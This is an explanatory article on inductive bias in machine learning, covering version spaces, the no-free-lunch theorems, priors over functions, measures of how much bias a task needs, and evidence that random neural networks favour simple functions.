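# Inductive bias in machine learning, and why researchers disagree about which biases a model has

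## What inductive bias means

In machine learning, inductive bias is whatever makes a learner (a program that learns from examples) choose one generalisation over another when both fit the training data. A learner sees finitely many examples, and those examples alone never determine the answers it must give for other inputs.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, illustrate this with a puzzle: if f(3) = 6, what is f(4)? The rule "always 6" gives 6, "add 3" gives 7, and "double it" gives 8. All three rules fit the one example, and so does an arbitrary rule that maps 3 to 6 and 4 to −51 or any other number. The example gives no reason to prefer 8 to 7. If a learner still answers 8, and then answers 10 for f(5) and 12 for f(6), its preference for doubling must come from the learner itself.

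In the puzzle, "always 6", "add 3" and "double it" are candidate rules, meaning generalisations that fit the training data and that an evaluator has chosen to test for. The single example is an ambiguous training set because all three rules fit it. The input 4 is a separating test item because the rules give different answers for it. The input 3 would be useless as a test because all three give 6.

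### Mitchell's definition and the version space

The standard definition comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the observed examples. By this definition, a learner shows no bias when it rejects the rule "add 5" because the observed output for 3 is 6, but it does when it chooses between rules that fit all the examples. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, quote Mitchell's definition but widen it to count even the requirement of consistency as a bias. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing neural networks, because the interesting cases are those in which several rules fit equally well.

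Mitchell also introduced the version space, the set of hypotheses that the learner can entertain and that no example contradicts. If a learner can entertain every constant rule, every "add c" rule and every "multiply by c" rule, it starts with infinitely many hypotheses. The example f(3) = 6 leaves one rule of each kind, and a second example, f(4) = 8, would leave only doubling. Much of the narrowing came from the choice of starting collection, which excluded rules such as "square it and subtract 3" even though that rule also fits f(3) = 6.

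*The Bias Involved in Version-Space Learning*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives an example in which a program has to predict whether a user will read an article, given yes-or-no features such as whether the article is about crime or music. There are 16 possible combinations of features, and the program has seen 5. If it may only consider conjunctions (lists of conditions that must all hold), it can already predict that the user will skip a music article that has nothing to do with crime, though it has never seen one. If it may consider every possible yes-or-no function of the features, the 5 examples fix only 5 of the 16 answers. That leaves 2¹¹ = 2,048 functions in the version space, the set of functions consistent with the examples. For any combination the program has not seen, exactly half of these functions predict "read"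 and half predict "skip", so the version space gives no basis for a prediction. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this point.

### Excluding hypotheses and ranking them

Limiting the program to conjunctions is a restriction bias, which means it excludes hypotheses outright. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives a simple example, a learner that can only fit straight lines, y = Ax + B. If the true function is a line, the learner needs only two points to find it, but it can't learn y = x² from any amount of data.

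A preference bias keeps every hypothesis available and ranks them. Decision trees classify an item by a series of questions about its features. They can represent any yes-or-no function of yes-or-no features, but the usual algorithms try small trees before large ones and stop when a small one fits. In their mid-1990s technical report *Machine Learning Bias, Statistical Bias, and Statistical Variance of Decision Tree Algorithms*, Dietterich and Kong call the two kinds absolute and relative bias. Gordon and desJardins similarly distinguish "representational" from "procedural" bias.

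One test answer may not reveal which kind of bias a learner has. Gordon and desJardins imagine a learner that must find out which blocks stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube, which is stable, and a small red sphere, which rolls off. A learner that goes by colour and size concludes that small blue blocks are stable, while one that goes by shape concludes that cubes are. The two hypotheses give different predictions for a small blue sphere. A learner that gets the blue sphere wrong may be unable to represent shape, or it may be able to represent shape but consider it last. The difference appears only once the blue sphere joins the training data. A learner that can't represent shape can't fit the data, because it has seen one small blue block that stays and another that rolls. The other learner goes on to consider shape and finds the right answer.

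### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function to the next layer. Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones, and gradient descent repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, write the step as

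w ← w − η ∇R(w)

where w stands for the weights, R(w) for the average loss on the training examples, ∇R(w) for its gradient and η for the size of the step. With large datasets engineers estimate the gradient from a small random batch of examples each time, which makes it stochastic gradient descent.

Chance enters training through the starting weights and the choice of batches, and a random seed is the number that fixes both. Two runs that differ only in their seed can both fit the training data yet make different predictions on new inputs, so careful experimenters train many copies before they attribute a bias to any cause. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained each of their networks 100 times.

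The architecture is the way the units connect. In a multilayer perceptron, the simplest design, every unit feeds every unit in the next layer. A convolutional network slides the same small filter across an image, so it responds to an edge or a texture the same way wherever the pattern appears. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, with "gates" that control what enters and leaves it. A transformer processes all positions of a sequence at once, and a mechanism called attention determines how much each position draws on each of the others. The transformer has no built-in representation of order, so its designers have to add information about position.

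A language model is a network, now almost always a transformer, that assigns probabilities to the next word or word fragment in a text. Developers first pretrain it, which means training it on a very large body of text. They may then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose.

An in-distribution test draws its items from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution test draws them from a different source. A model can do much worse on the second kind. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs on many small remainder-arithmetic tasks. In each task, the network had to infer a function from noisy examples, and the divisor was always odd. Given 40 examples of a task, the networks had a mean squared error of 0.05 with divisors from training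 and 0.81 with even divisors. Out-of-distribution items are especially important for studying bias because candidate rules that agree on all the training data will often agree on similar items too, and researchers can't use items on which the rules agree to determine which one a model learned.

Restriction explains little about networks like these because it leaves nearly every function in the version space. Arbel and colleagues review theorems showing that a network with a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain if it is wide enough, and that a two-layer network with more weights than training examples can fit any set of answers to those examples. That leaves ranking to explain the bias. Accordingly, *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics,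 describes the bias of large networks as a collection of soft constraints from many sources.

Nobody writes that ranking down, and it is hard to work out from the design. In a small example from *Meta-Learning the Inductive Biases of Simple Neural Circuits* (2022), two simple networks of different depth learn to classify the same three points but generalise differently, for reasons that are not obvious.

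### Other things called bias

Statisticians use the word for a systematic error. Train a learner on many different training sets of the same size, average its predictions at a point x, and subtract the true value:

bias(x) = average prediction at x − f(x)

Dietterich and Kong describe a learner that fits straight lines to a sine wave and misses at every bump, no matter how many times it is trained. Variance is the scatter of the predictions around their average. For numerical predictions, the expected squared error, measured against the true function, is the squared bias plus the variance.

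A badly chosen inductive bias tends to produce statistical bias, but it can also cause errors that statistical bias doesn't measure. Dietterich and Kong trained 200 decision trees to separate two classes along a diagonal line. Their algorithm, C4.5, splits on one feature at a time, so each tree can only approximate the diagonal with steps. This inductive bias is strong and unsuited to the task. Yet of the average tree's 821 errors on a grid of 22,801 points, only 177 were systematic and so counted as statistical bias. The steps fell in different places in different trees, so the errors they caused largely cancelled out across the trees.

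Social bias is unequal treatment of people from different groups, as in "racial bias" or "gender bias". Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, propose that all these uses of "bias" share the idea of breaking some relevant symmetry, and that whether the break is a fault depends on the case. On their account, any learner that generalises must treat some hypotheses unequally, so "bias" in "inductive bias" does not imply a fault.

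The bias term of a unit in a neural network is the constant that the unit adds to its weighted sum. In y = Ax + B, B is a bias term, whereas the decision to consider only lines is an inductive bias.

"Implicit bias" causes more confusion, because it is one part of inductive bias. In machine learning it usually means the tendency of gradient descent to arrive at some solutions rather than others when many fit the data. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) object to explaining generalisation by this tendency alone, since networks trained without gradients can also generalise and other researchers had seen a preference for simple functions in untrained networks.

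### Where a network's bias comes from

The other parts are the architecture, the initial weights, the objective (the loss that training lowers), the length of training and any data the network learned from earlier. The length of training matters because a network that already fits its examples can keep changing its answers to other inputs. The form of the data also matters. Bencomo and colleagues presented the same objects to networks as pictures and as strings of bits, and the scores differed.

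Their experiment is mainly about initial weights, and it suggests that architecture matters less than is often assumed. The networks had to learn a concept, such as "red and square", from a few labelled objects. After 200 training steps from random weights on five objects, average accuracy ranged from 64% for multilayer perceptrons on pictures to 73% for LSTMs on bits. The researchers then used meta-learning, which trains a network over many such tasks to find initial weights from which it can learn a new one in a single step. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 86%, and the differences between architectures shrank to a few percentage points. The initial weights may not explain all of this improvement, because the method also tuned the size and direction of that step. The test concepts also came from the same source as the training concepts, which is the easiest case for meta-learning. Still,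 the same architecture can evidently have very different biases.

A model's inductive bias can be built in or acquired from data. Built-in bias comes from the architecture, initialisation, optimiser and training objective, and is present before the model is trained on any data. Acquired bias comes from earlier training and is stored in the weights. Meta-learned starting weights count as acquired bias, even though later training starts from them.

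### Two meanings of "the model's bias"

A claim such as "transformers are biased towards simple rules" can therefore mean two things. It may be about an untrained architecture and its training procedure, which researchers can test by training networks from many random seeds on ambiguous data and seeing which rule they tend to follow. Or it may be about how one trained model generalizes from a few new examples, given everything it learned before.

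*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) is a study of the second sort. The researchers took a network trained on the paths of orbiting bodies and fine-tuned it on a small dataset of the forces acting on those bodies. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples to predict the remaining forces. Its predictions were poor, and the laws of gravity they implied looked nothing like Newton's. The result is evidence about what this network learned from orbits, and it doesn't show that transformers in general have difficulty learning Newtonian physics.

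Earlier experiments on networks trained from scratch often found that they relied on shallow shortcuts and failed to combine known parts in new ways. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) warns against applying such findings to pretrained networks, which can have an entirely different set of biases. Finding out what pretraining contributed requires comparing a pretrained network with one that has the same architecture but no pretraining.

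Some of the disagreement in the literature goes away once it is clear which of the two a study measured, but much of it remains. Kharitonov and Chaabouni, working with untrained networks, concluded that transformers favour hierarchical rules, which use nested structure, over linear rules, which use position in the sequence. Other researchers have trained transformers from scratch and reported a linear preference. Examining the architecture alone cannot settle the matter. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) acknowledges that the field still lacks descriptors that would compare architectures precisely without running them on data. Every conclusion therefore comes from an experiment in which researchers chose the candidate rules, test items, scoring method and training schedule, and it is unclear how much of the disagreement is about transformers and how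 much is about those choices.

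## Why every learner needs a bias, and how much

The article-predicting program that allowed every yes-or-no function had no basis for predicting unseen cases. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved more generally that if every possible target function (the true rule behind the data) counts equally, all learning algorithms have the same average error on inputs outside the training set. According to the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, this result assumes that the labels contain no noise and that an algorithm's score is the share of unseen inputs it gets wrong.

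There are eight three-bit inputs, from 000 to 111, and a function can assign 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Suppose a learner has seen five of the inputs: 000, 001 and 010 with output 0, and 100 and 101 with output 1. The outputs for 011, 110 and 111 are still unknown, so 2³ = 8 functions fit the data, one for each way of filling them in.

An obvious guess is that the output copies the first bit, which gives 0, 1, 1 for the unseen inputs. Another learner could fit the same five examples and give the opposite answers, 1, 0, 0. The table shows how many answers each gets right under each of the eight remaining functions.

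| True outputs for 011, 110, 111 | Copying the first bit (0, 1, 1) | Contrary learner (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Each learner beats the other in four rows, and both get half the unseen inputs right on average. Any other set of guesses would have the same average, because for each unseen input four of the functions output 1 and four output 0. More data would not help, because after seven examples two functions remain and the learner still has even odds on the last input.

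Cleverer methods do no better. In cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms, an engineer holds back some of the training data, trains each algorithm on the rest and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on the held-back data. Wolpert compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the algorithm that makes the most errors, and finds that neither method has an advantage when averaged over all target functions.

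The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) paraphrases the theorem as "You can't learn from data without making assumptions". It objects to citing the theorem to argue that no one model can be best at everything, as people often do. The paraphrase is closer to the proof. Averaged uniformly over all possible functions, a learner designed for molecules also gets only half its predictions right, so the theorem gives no reason to specialise. Any such reason has to come from facts about which functions occur in practice.

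### Bias as a prior over functions

A learner's assumptions can be expressed as a prior over functions, which is the probability it gives each input-output function before it sees data. The learner then rules out the functions that contradict the examples and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Averaging uniformly over the three-bit functions amounts to giving each one a prior probability of 1/256.

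Suppose instead that a learner gives "copy the first bit" a prior of 1/10 and divides the other 9/10 equally among the remaining 255 functions. The five examples eliminate all but seven of those 255, and the seven have a combined prior of only about 0.025. The probability of copying is now 0.1/0.125, or about 80%, and the learner can predict an output of 1 for 111 with 89% confidence. This confidence is an advantage if simple functions such as copying are common, but it is misplaced if the true function comes from a uniform draw.

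*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes inductive bias in these terms. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise equates it, from a Bayesian perspective, with assumptions about the function before any observations. A restriction bias then gives some functions a prior probability of zero, which no amount of data can raise, while a preference bias gives every function a nonzero one.

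A neural network's prior over functions follows from the distribution of its weights. Each setting of the weights computes a function, and a function has a high prior if many likely settings compute it. Training does not necessarily select among the functions that fit the training data in proportion to this prior, because the optimiser can introduce further bias.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses polynomials to show how much depends on the prior and how little on the set of available functions. He takes a polynomial with many terms, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, and fits it by minimising

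misfit to the data + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

The penalty grows with the order of the term. If γ is 2, the penalty on a coefficient of x¹⁰ is 1,024 times the penalty on an equal constant term. Many wiggly curves can pass through points on a straight line, but the line has the lowest penalty. The polynomial can still use the higher terms when the data are complicated. Wilson compared a second-order polynomial, an unpenalised fifteenth-order one and a penalised fifteenth-order one on three problems with training sets of various sizes. The penalised one did as well as the others or better throughout. He calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias and argues that engineers should generally use it instead of excluding hypotheses.

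### The reply from structured data

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) accept the theorem but argue that it matters little in practice, because nearly all the functions in the uniform average are noise. They measure randomness by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so at most one string of bits in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. A list of labels drawn uniformly is therefore almost certain to have no pattern that a learner could exploit.

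Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on tables of data and on small photographs, then used the networks' predictions to encode the correct labels. For most of the datasets, this took far fewer bits than listing the labels directly, even counting the bits needed to describe the network. If data from unrelated fields are all compressible, one soft preference for simplicity could work for all of them.

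Wilson supports the argument with a theorem about generalisation. Fix a prior P(h) over a countable set of hypotheses before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[(ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n]

where R(h) is the expected error on new data, R̂(h) the error on the n training examples and Δ the range of possible errors. The size of the hypothesis set does not appear. A learner may have an enormous number of functions available and still come with a guarantee, provided the one it chooses had a reasonably high prior and fits the data. The penalty also grows slowly, since it depends on the logarithm of the prior. Goldblum and colleagues consider an engineer who picks the best of 100 million models by testing them on 20,000 held-out examples. They calculate that, with over 99% probability, its error on new data will exceed its held-out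 error by less than 3.4 percentage points.

The bound is low only when the prior matches the data, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a match. Goldblum and colleagues therefore tested whether networks match data they weren't designed for. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks and turned each row into an image, with one pixel per feature. Neighbouring pixels in these images have no special relation, so a convolutional network's preference for local patterns should not help. A small convolutional network nevertheless classified the rows well, and a bound calculated from its compressed size accounted for most of its performance. This is good evidence that its bias is useful beyond images, though it doesn't show that a convolutional network is the best choice for tables.

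Their evidence from untrained language models is narrower. They gave GPT-2, an early language model, random weights and had it generate binary sequences of ten symbols. It produced simple sequences exponentially more often than complex ones. But they measured complexity by the length of the shortest unit that produces the sequence when repeated, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. A network that merely tends to repeat itself would give the same result.

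A further experiment combined two image classifiers. GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network, does better on small datasets, while ViT-B/16, a large transformer, does better on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. A weighted average of their outputs, with a penalty on the transformer's weight, performed well on both the small datasets and ImageNet, so an engineer would not have to choose between the two models based on the amount of data.

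Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that a function can be simple by Kolmogorov's measure and still be hard for a transformer. A transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input, so it cannot carry out many algorithms that a short program could express. Other researchers have found that it fails on simple recursive problems.

### How well one bias serves many tasks

A general-purpose design can do well on many tasks and still be far from the best on each. Measuring how much performance it loses requires comparing it with designs tuned to particular tasks. Teney and colleagues did this by changing the nonlinear functions in a transformer. These are mainly the GeLU, a smooth curve applied to each unit's weighted sum, and the softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions.

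They replaced these functions with splines, here curves made of straight segments between adjustable points. They first tuned the splines to one dataset while training several networks that shared them. Each network had its own weights, and part of the data was set aside for tuning the splines, so that the splines would not suit only one set of weights. They then froze the splines, discarded the weights and trained a new network from scratch, on the same task or a different one. The splines are part of the new network's architecture, and so part of its built-in bias.

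The researchers used eight algorithmic tasks, including adding four-digit numbers, copying sequences and doing nested arithmetic with remainders. With splines tuned to the task, networks learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast as a standard transformer whose training settings the researchers had also tuned for each task. On some tasks, results also varied much less between random seeds. The gains rarely carried over to other tasks, though some transferred between closely related ones, such as addition with the digits in normal and in reversed order. Many of the tuned designs did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they weren't tuned for.

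Tuning helped much less with language. On FineWeb, a large collection of English web pages, the best standard 12-layer network had a loss of 3.72 and the tuned one 3.68. Tuning did not improve the two-layer network. Using a different language or code dataset to tune the splines made little difference. The standard transformer seems close to a good design for text but much further from one for arithmetic.

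*Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, a second 2026 study led by Damien Teney, extended the comparison to more than 6,000 models of 40 to 120 million parameters, using seven datasets of English text, computer code and school mathematics. Each new model received only 128 numbers from the tuning stage, the values that define two splines. Splines tuned to the target dataset improved results on all seven. Splines tuned to natural language generally helped with other language datasets and with code, and did about as well as the standard functions on mathematics. Splines tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard functions on language and code.

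Mathematics turned out to be several domains. Tuned splines raised accuracy by 1.3% in a model trained on many types of question, and by 3.5% to 7.5% in models trained on a single type. To check whether the splines had merely adapted to surface features such as vocabulary size, the researchers repeated the tuning on scrambled sequences, which keep those features but lose the order. The resulting splines worked very poorly.

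The study describes these findings as consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. This is true but not very informative, because the opposite findings would have been consistent with it too. The theorem concerns an average over all functions, and seven real datasets are a tiny part of that. The experiments do count against the stronger version of the reply, that a single architecture's preference for simplicity is about as good as any other on real data. The weaker version, that one learner can do well on many tasks, is still tenable, and the small differences on language give it some support.

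There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the gains. The models are small, and the advantage might shrink with more parameters and data. The scores for language and code measure how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks for users. The standard transformer came from a public contest for fast training on FineWeb, so it was not a neutral baseline.

A prior's probabilities must add up to 1, so favouring functions useful for arithmetic leaves less probability for those useful for prose. But the loss could be small. A learner whose prior was an equal mixture of an arithmetic specialist's and a prose specialist's would give every function at least half the probability that either specialist gave it. Engineers can't yet build such a mixture into a transformer on demand, and according to the second study, they still match architectures to data largely by trial and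 error.

### Measuring the amount of bias

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, propose a way to measure how much bias a task requires. Draw a hypothesis at random from those that fit the training data. The less likely it is to generalise well, the more information a learner needs from somewhere other than the data:

I = −log P(test error ≤ ε | the hypothesis fits the training data)

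Here ε is the largest acceptable error, and logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. In the three-bit example, eight functions fit the five examples. If all eight are equally likely and only copying the first bit is acceptable, the probability is 1/8 and the task requires 3 bits of bias. A sixth example would halve the number of functions that fit, reducing the requirement to 2 bits. With only five examples, allowing up to one mistake on the three unseen inputs would reduce the requirement to 1 bit, because four of the eight functions would be acceptable.

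The 2023 definition starts from a uniform distribution over hypotheses. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, make the base distribution an explicit part of the formula:

I = −log P(test error ≤ ε), for a hypothesis h drawn from p_h

They usually define p_h over only the hypotheses already fitted to the training data. If p_h gives copying a probability of one half, the task requires only 1 further bit. For the learner that began with a prior of 1/10 and ended at 80%, the task requires about a third of a bit.

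The choice of hypothesis space matters just as much. Take a space of eight functions: always 0, always 1, copy one of the three bits, or reverse one of them. Only copying the first bit fits the five examples, so the measure gives 0 bits for the same task and the same data. This is because whoever chose the smaller space already supplied the missing information, not because the task itself became easier. Boopathy and colleagues make the same point about ImageNet, which requires less additional bias when the space contains only convolutional networks than when it contains neural networks in general.

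A uniform distribution doesn't avoid the choice either. Hypotheses usually have parameters, and a uniform distribution over the parameters gives more weight to functions that many parameter settings produce. If the same functions are described with different parameters, a uniform distribution over the new parameters can weight those functions differently. The number of bits therefore depends on the starting distribution, and figures based on different starting distributions aren't comparable.

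Nobody can count the functions for realistic tasks. The 2023 paper instead calculates an approximate upper bound under strong simplifying assumptions, for example that the images in each class lie on a separate sphere. The bound is higher for ImageNet than for the simpler image datasets CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), as one would expect. The 2024 method samples hypotheses that fit the training data, either by training networks or by drawing from a statistical model, and records their test errors. Since few or none of the samples may reach the target error, the researchers fit a curve to the errors to estimate how rare such hypotheses are. The estimate therefore depends on how well the curve describes cases that the sample may not contain.

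The same formula can measure how much bias a model provides if ε is set to the model's own test error. A model with fewer restrictions can provide more bias by this measure. In the 2023 experiments, some vision transformers outperformed convolutional networks on ImageNet and so scored higher, even though transformers place fewer constraints on how they process an image.

The formula for the amount of bias uses only the error, so two models with the same amount can prefer different functions. Suppose the true rule is to copy the first bit, and two learners have fitted the five examples. One outputs 1 whenever the first bit is 1, except on 111. The other outputs 1 whenever the first bit is 1 or the last two bits are both 1. Each makes one mistake on the three unseen inputs, so if the eight functions that fit the examples are equally likely, each learner provides 1 bit of bias. They follow different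 rules, but their answers differ only on 011 and 111.

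## Random networks: in what sense networks prefer simple functions

Researchers can sample from a network's prior over functions to find out which functions it is most likely to compute before training. They set the network's weights at random, work out which function it computes, and repeat this millions of times. The share of draws that produce a given function estimates that function's prior probability.

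A single unit shows why some functions are more common than others in random networks. Suppose the unit has one input x, which is 0 or 1, one weight w and one constant b, and outputs 1 when wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse it. If w and b are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the unit computes "always 1" when b and w + b, the values of wx + b for the two inputs, are both positive. This happens in 3/8 of draws. "Always 0" is equally likely, and copying and reversing each have a probability of 1/8. The constant functions are more common because b contributes to both values, so they tend to have the same sign.

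### Counting what random networks compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied this method to a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The units were ReLUs, which leave a positive sum unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For each draw of the weights, they ran the network on all 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and recorded the answers as a string of 128 zeros and ones, which identifies the function. They drew weights up to ten billion times, counted how often each string appeared, and compared that frequency with the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure comes from a compression algorithm that cuts a string into pieces, mostly copies of earlier material, and it rises with the number of pieces.

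Some functions appeared again and again in the ten billion draws, and all the common ones had low complexity. If all 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3 × 10³⁸) were equally likely, that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(r ln 2¹²⁸), which is about 1.1% for the first and 0.11% for the tenth. If this pattern holds for all 2¹²⁸ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude. The sample can't confirm that, because a function that appears once in ten billion draws gets an estimated probability of 10⁻¹⁰ even if its true probability is far lower.

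The researchers had predicted the link with complexity from a general bound on random inputs to a fixed procedure:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. Roughly, the bound holds because an efficient code gives short labels to common results. If a function turns up once in a thousand draws, about ten bits are enough to identify it to someone who knows the network's design. So any common function has a short description, provided that the design is easy to describe. The bound limits how common a complex function can be, but simple functions can still be rare.

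Random networks' bias towards simple functions goes beyond a tendency to give the same answer to most inputs, as the single unit did. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained networks only on target functions with equal numbers of zeros and ones, and the networks still generalised better when the target was less complex. The researchers also sampled a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and again found that the more probable labellings were simpler, but there they measured complexity by how many images had a near neighbour with a different label, which is closer to sensitivity than to compressibility.

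### How strong the preference has to be

A random network could be more likely to produce any given simple function than any given complex one and still produce a complex function almost every time, because there are so many more complex functions. The number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, doubling with each extra bit.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that the two effects roughly cancel in standard networks. The probability of an individual function with complexity K falls as about 2⁻ᴷ, while the number of such functions rises as 2ᴷ, so the total probability is nearly the same at every level of complexity. With even a slightly weaker preference for simplicity, complex functions would be more likely in total than simple ones. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9K), the total would grow as 2^(0.1K), and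 functions with a complexity of 120 would together be about a thousand times as likely as those with a complexity of 20.

To see whether this affects learning, the researchers needed networks with a weaker preference. Drawing the random weights from a wider distribution hardly changes the preference in ReLU networks, but it does weaken it in networks that use tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The researchers therefore built ten-layer tanh networks with seven inputs and varied the standard deviation of the weights from 1 to 8. They estimated that at 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But complex functions outnumber simple ones by so much that most draws still produced complex functions.

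They then trained networks with narrow and wide initial weights on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts, until the networks made no training errors. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set. When the target was simple, the networks with narrow initial weights made clearly fewer errors on the other 64 inputs. They usually learned a function simpler than the target, while the networks with wide initial weights usually learned a more complex one. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets. In larger networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, wider initial weights also made generalisation worse.

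### Architecture or gradient descent

Mingard and colleagues attribute the preference for simple functions to the architecture, though they varied the distribution of the starting weights. Their experiment is evidence against the rival view that gradient descent steers networks to simple functions regardless of the prior, because gradient descent did not make up for a prior that only weakly favored them. But widening the distribution also changes where gradient descent starts, so the experiment alone doesn't separate the two explanations.

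A function with error rate ε has a probability of (1 − ε)ᵐ of getting m random training examples right. The researchers calculated this probability for the most accurate functions at each level of complexity and multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The results closely matched the complexity of the functions that the trained networks found, with both narrow and wide weights, even though the calculation does not involve gradient descent.

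Valle Pérez and colleagues had earlier made a more direct comparison by repeatedly training their small network on 118 of the 128 inputs and recording how often training arrived at each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions that fit. The frequencies were close to the prior's predictions, but the match was much worse when they assumed a narrower distribution of weights. They used two variants of stochastic gradient descent because the plain version failed to reach zero training error on this task.

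*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports an experiment on the other side. Paren trained small transformers to label strings of bits. The label was 1 if a particular half of the positions, unknown to the learner, contained an odd number of ones. With 18-bit strings, 8,000 training examples and 10,000 training steps, the transformer got 88.9% of the training examples and 75.7% of the test examples right. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it got 50.6% and 50.1%, no better than guessing. If a learner chose among fitting functions in proportion to a fixed prior, adding correct examples could only make it more likely to choose the true one. The failure must therefore come from gradient descent, which made slower progress on the more varied data. With ten times as many steps, the transformer learned the rule perfectly from the 80,000 examples.

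This case shows that a prior over functions leaves out how long training takes to reach each function. It is not strictly an example of inductive bias, because the network with 80,000 examples never fitted its training data. Paren also cites a 2019 study by Nakkiran and colleagues, which found that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent first learn a nearly linear function and then more complex ones, an order that a fixed prior also cannot describe.

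For small networks that train until they fit the data, the evidence suggests that the preference for simple functions comes mainly from the prior. Mingard and colleagues don't extend this claim to the largest models. They think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases the optimiser adds.

If the preference for simple functions comes from the prior, changing a network's design should change the preference. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues argue that the preference depends on particular components. According to Paren, these include the nonlinear functions, the connections that let a signal skip a layer, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within a layer. In a 2025 follow-up, the same group designed nonlinear functions that make a network favour complex functions instead. The preference for simplicity is therefore a property of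 commonly used designs, and other networks need not have it. According to *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (Chang, Wang and Sun, 2025), the follow-up also found that different tasks benefit from preferences of different strengths.

### Four meanings of "simple"

Researchers who report a preference for simple functions use different measures of simplicity. A function may be simple because a short program computes it, because a compression algorithm can shorten its list of outputs, because it contains only low frequencies (its output varies slowly as the input changes), or because it has low sensitivity (changing one part of an input rarely changes the output). Paren lists several more definitions, such as the number of straight pieces in the boundary between two classes. He expects the definitions to agree closely except on specially constructed functions.

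Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that their measures of complexity agreed broadly but not completely. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but a standard compression algorithm treats them as patternless.

Parity is simple when measured by program length but complex when measured by sensitivity. The parity of ten bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A short program computes it by adding the bits and taking the remainder after division by 2. But flipping any bit of any input changes the answer, so its sensitivity is 10, the highest possible.

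An arbitrary lookup table on three of the ten input bits takes about 15 bits of information to specify. About 7 identify which of the 120 possible sets of three input bits it uses, and 8 give the table's eight entries. The other seven input bits never affect the answer, so the function's sensitivity is at most 3. The table below compares these functions with some others. Its middle column counts only the information needed beyond a fixed instruction, such as "add up the bits" or "look up the answer".

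| Function of ten bits | Extra information needed | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | none | 0 |
| Copy one chosen bit | about 3 bits | 1 |
| Arbitrary table on three chosen bits | about 15 bits | at most 3 |
| Arbitrary table on all ten bits | 1,024 bits | about 5 |
| Parity of all ten bits | none | 10 |

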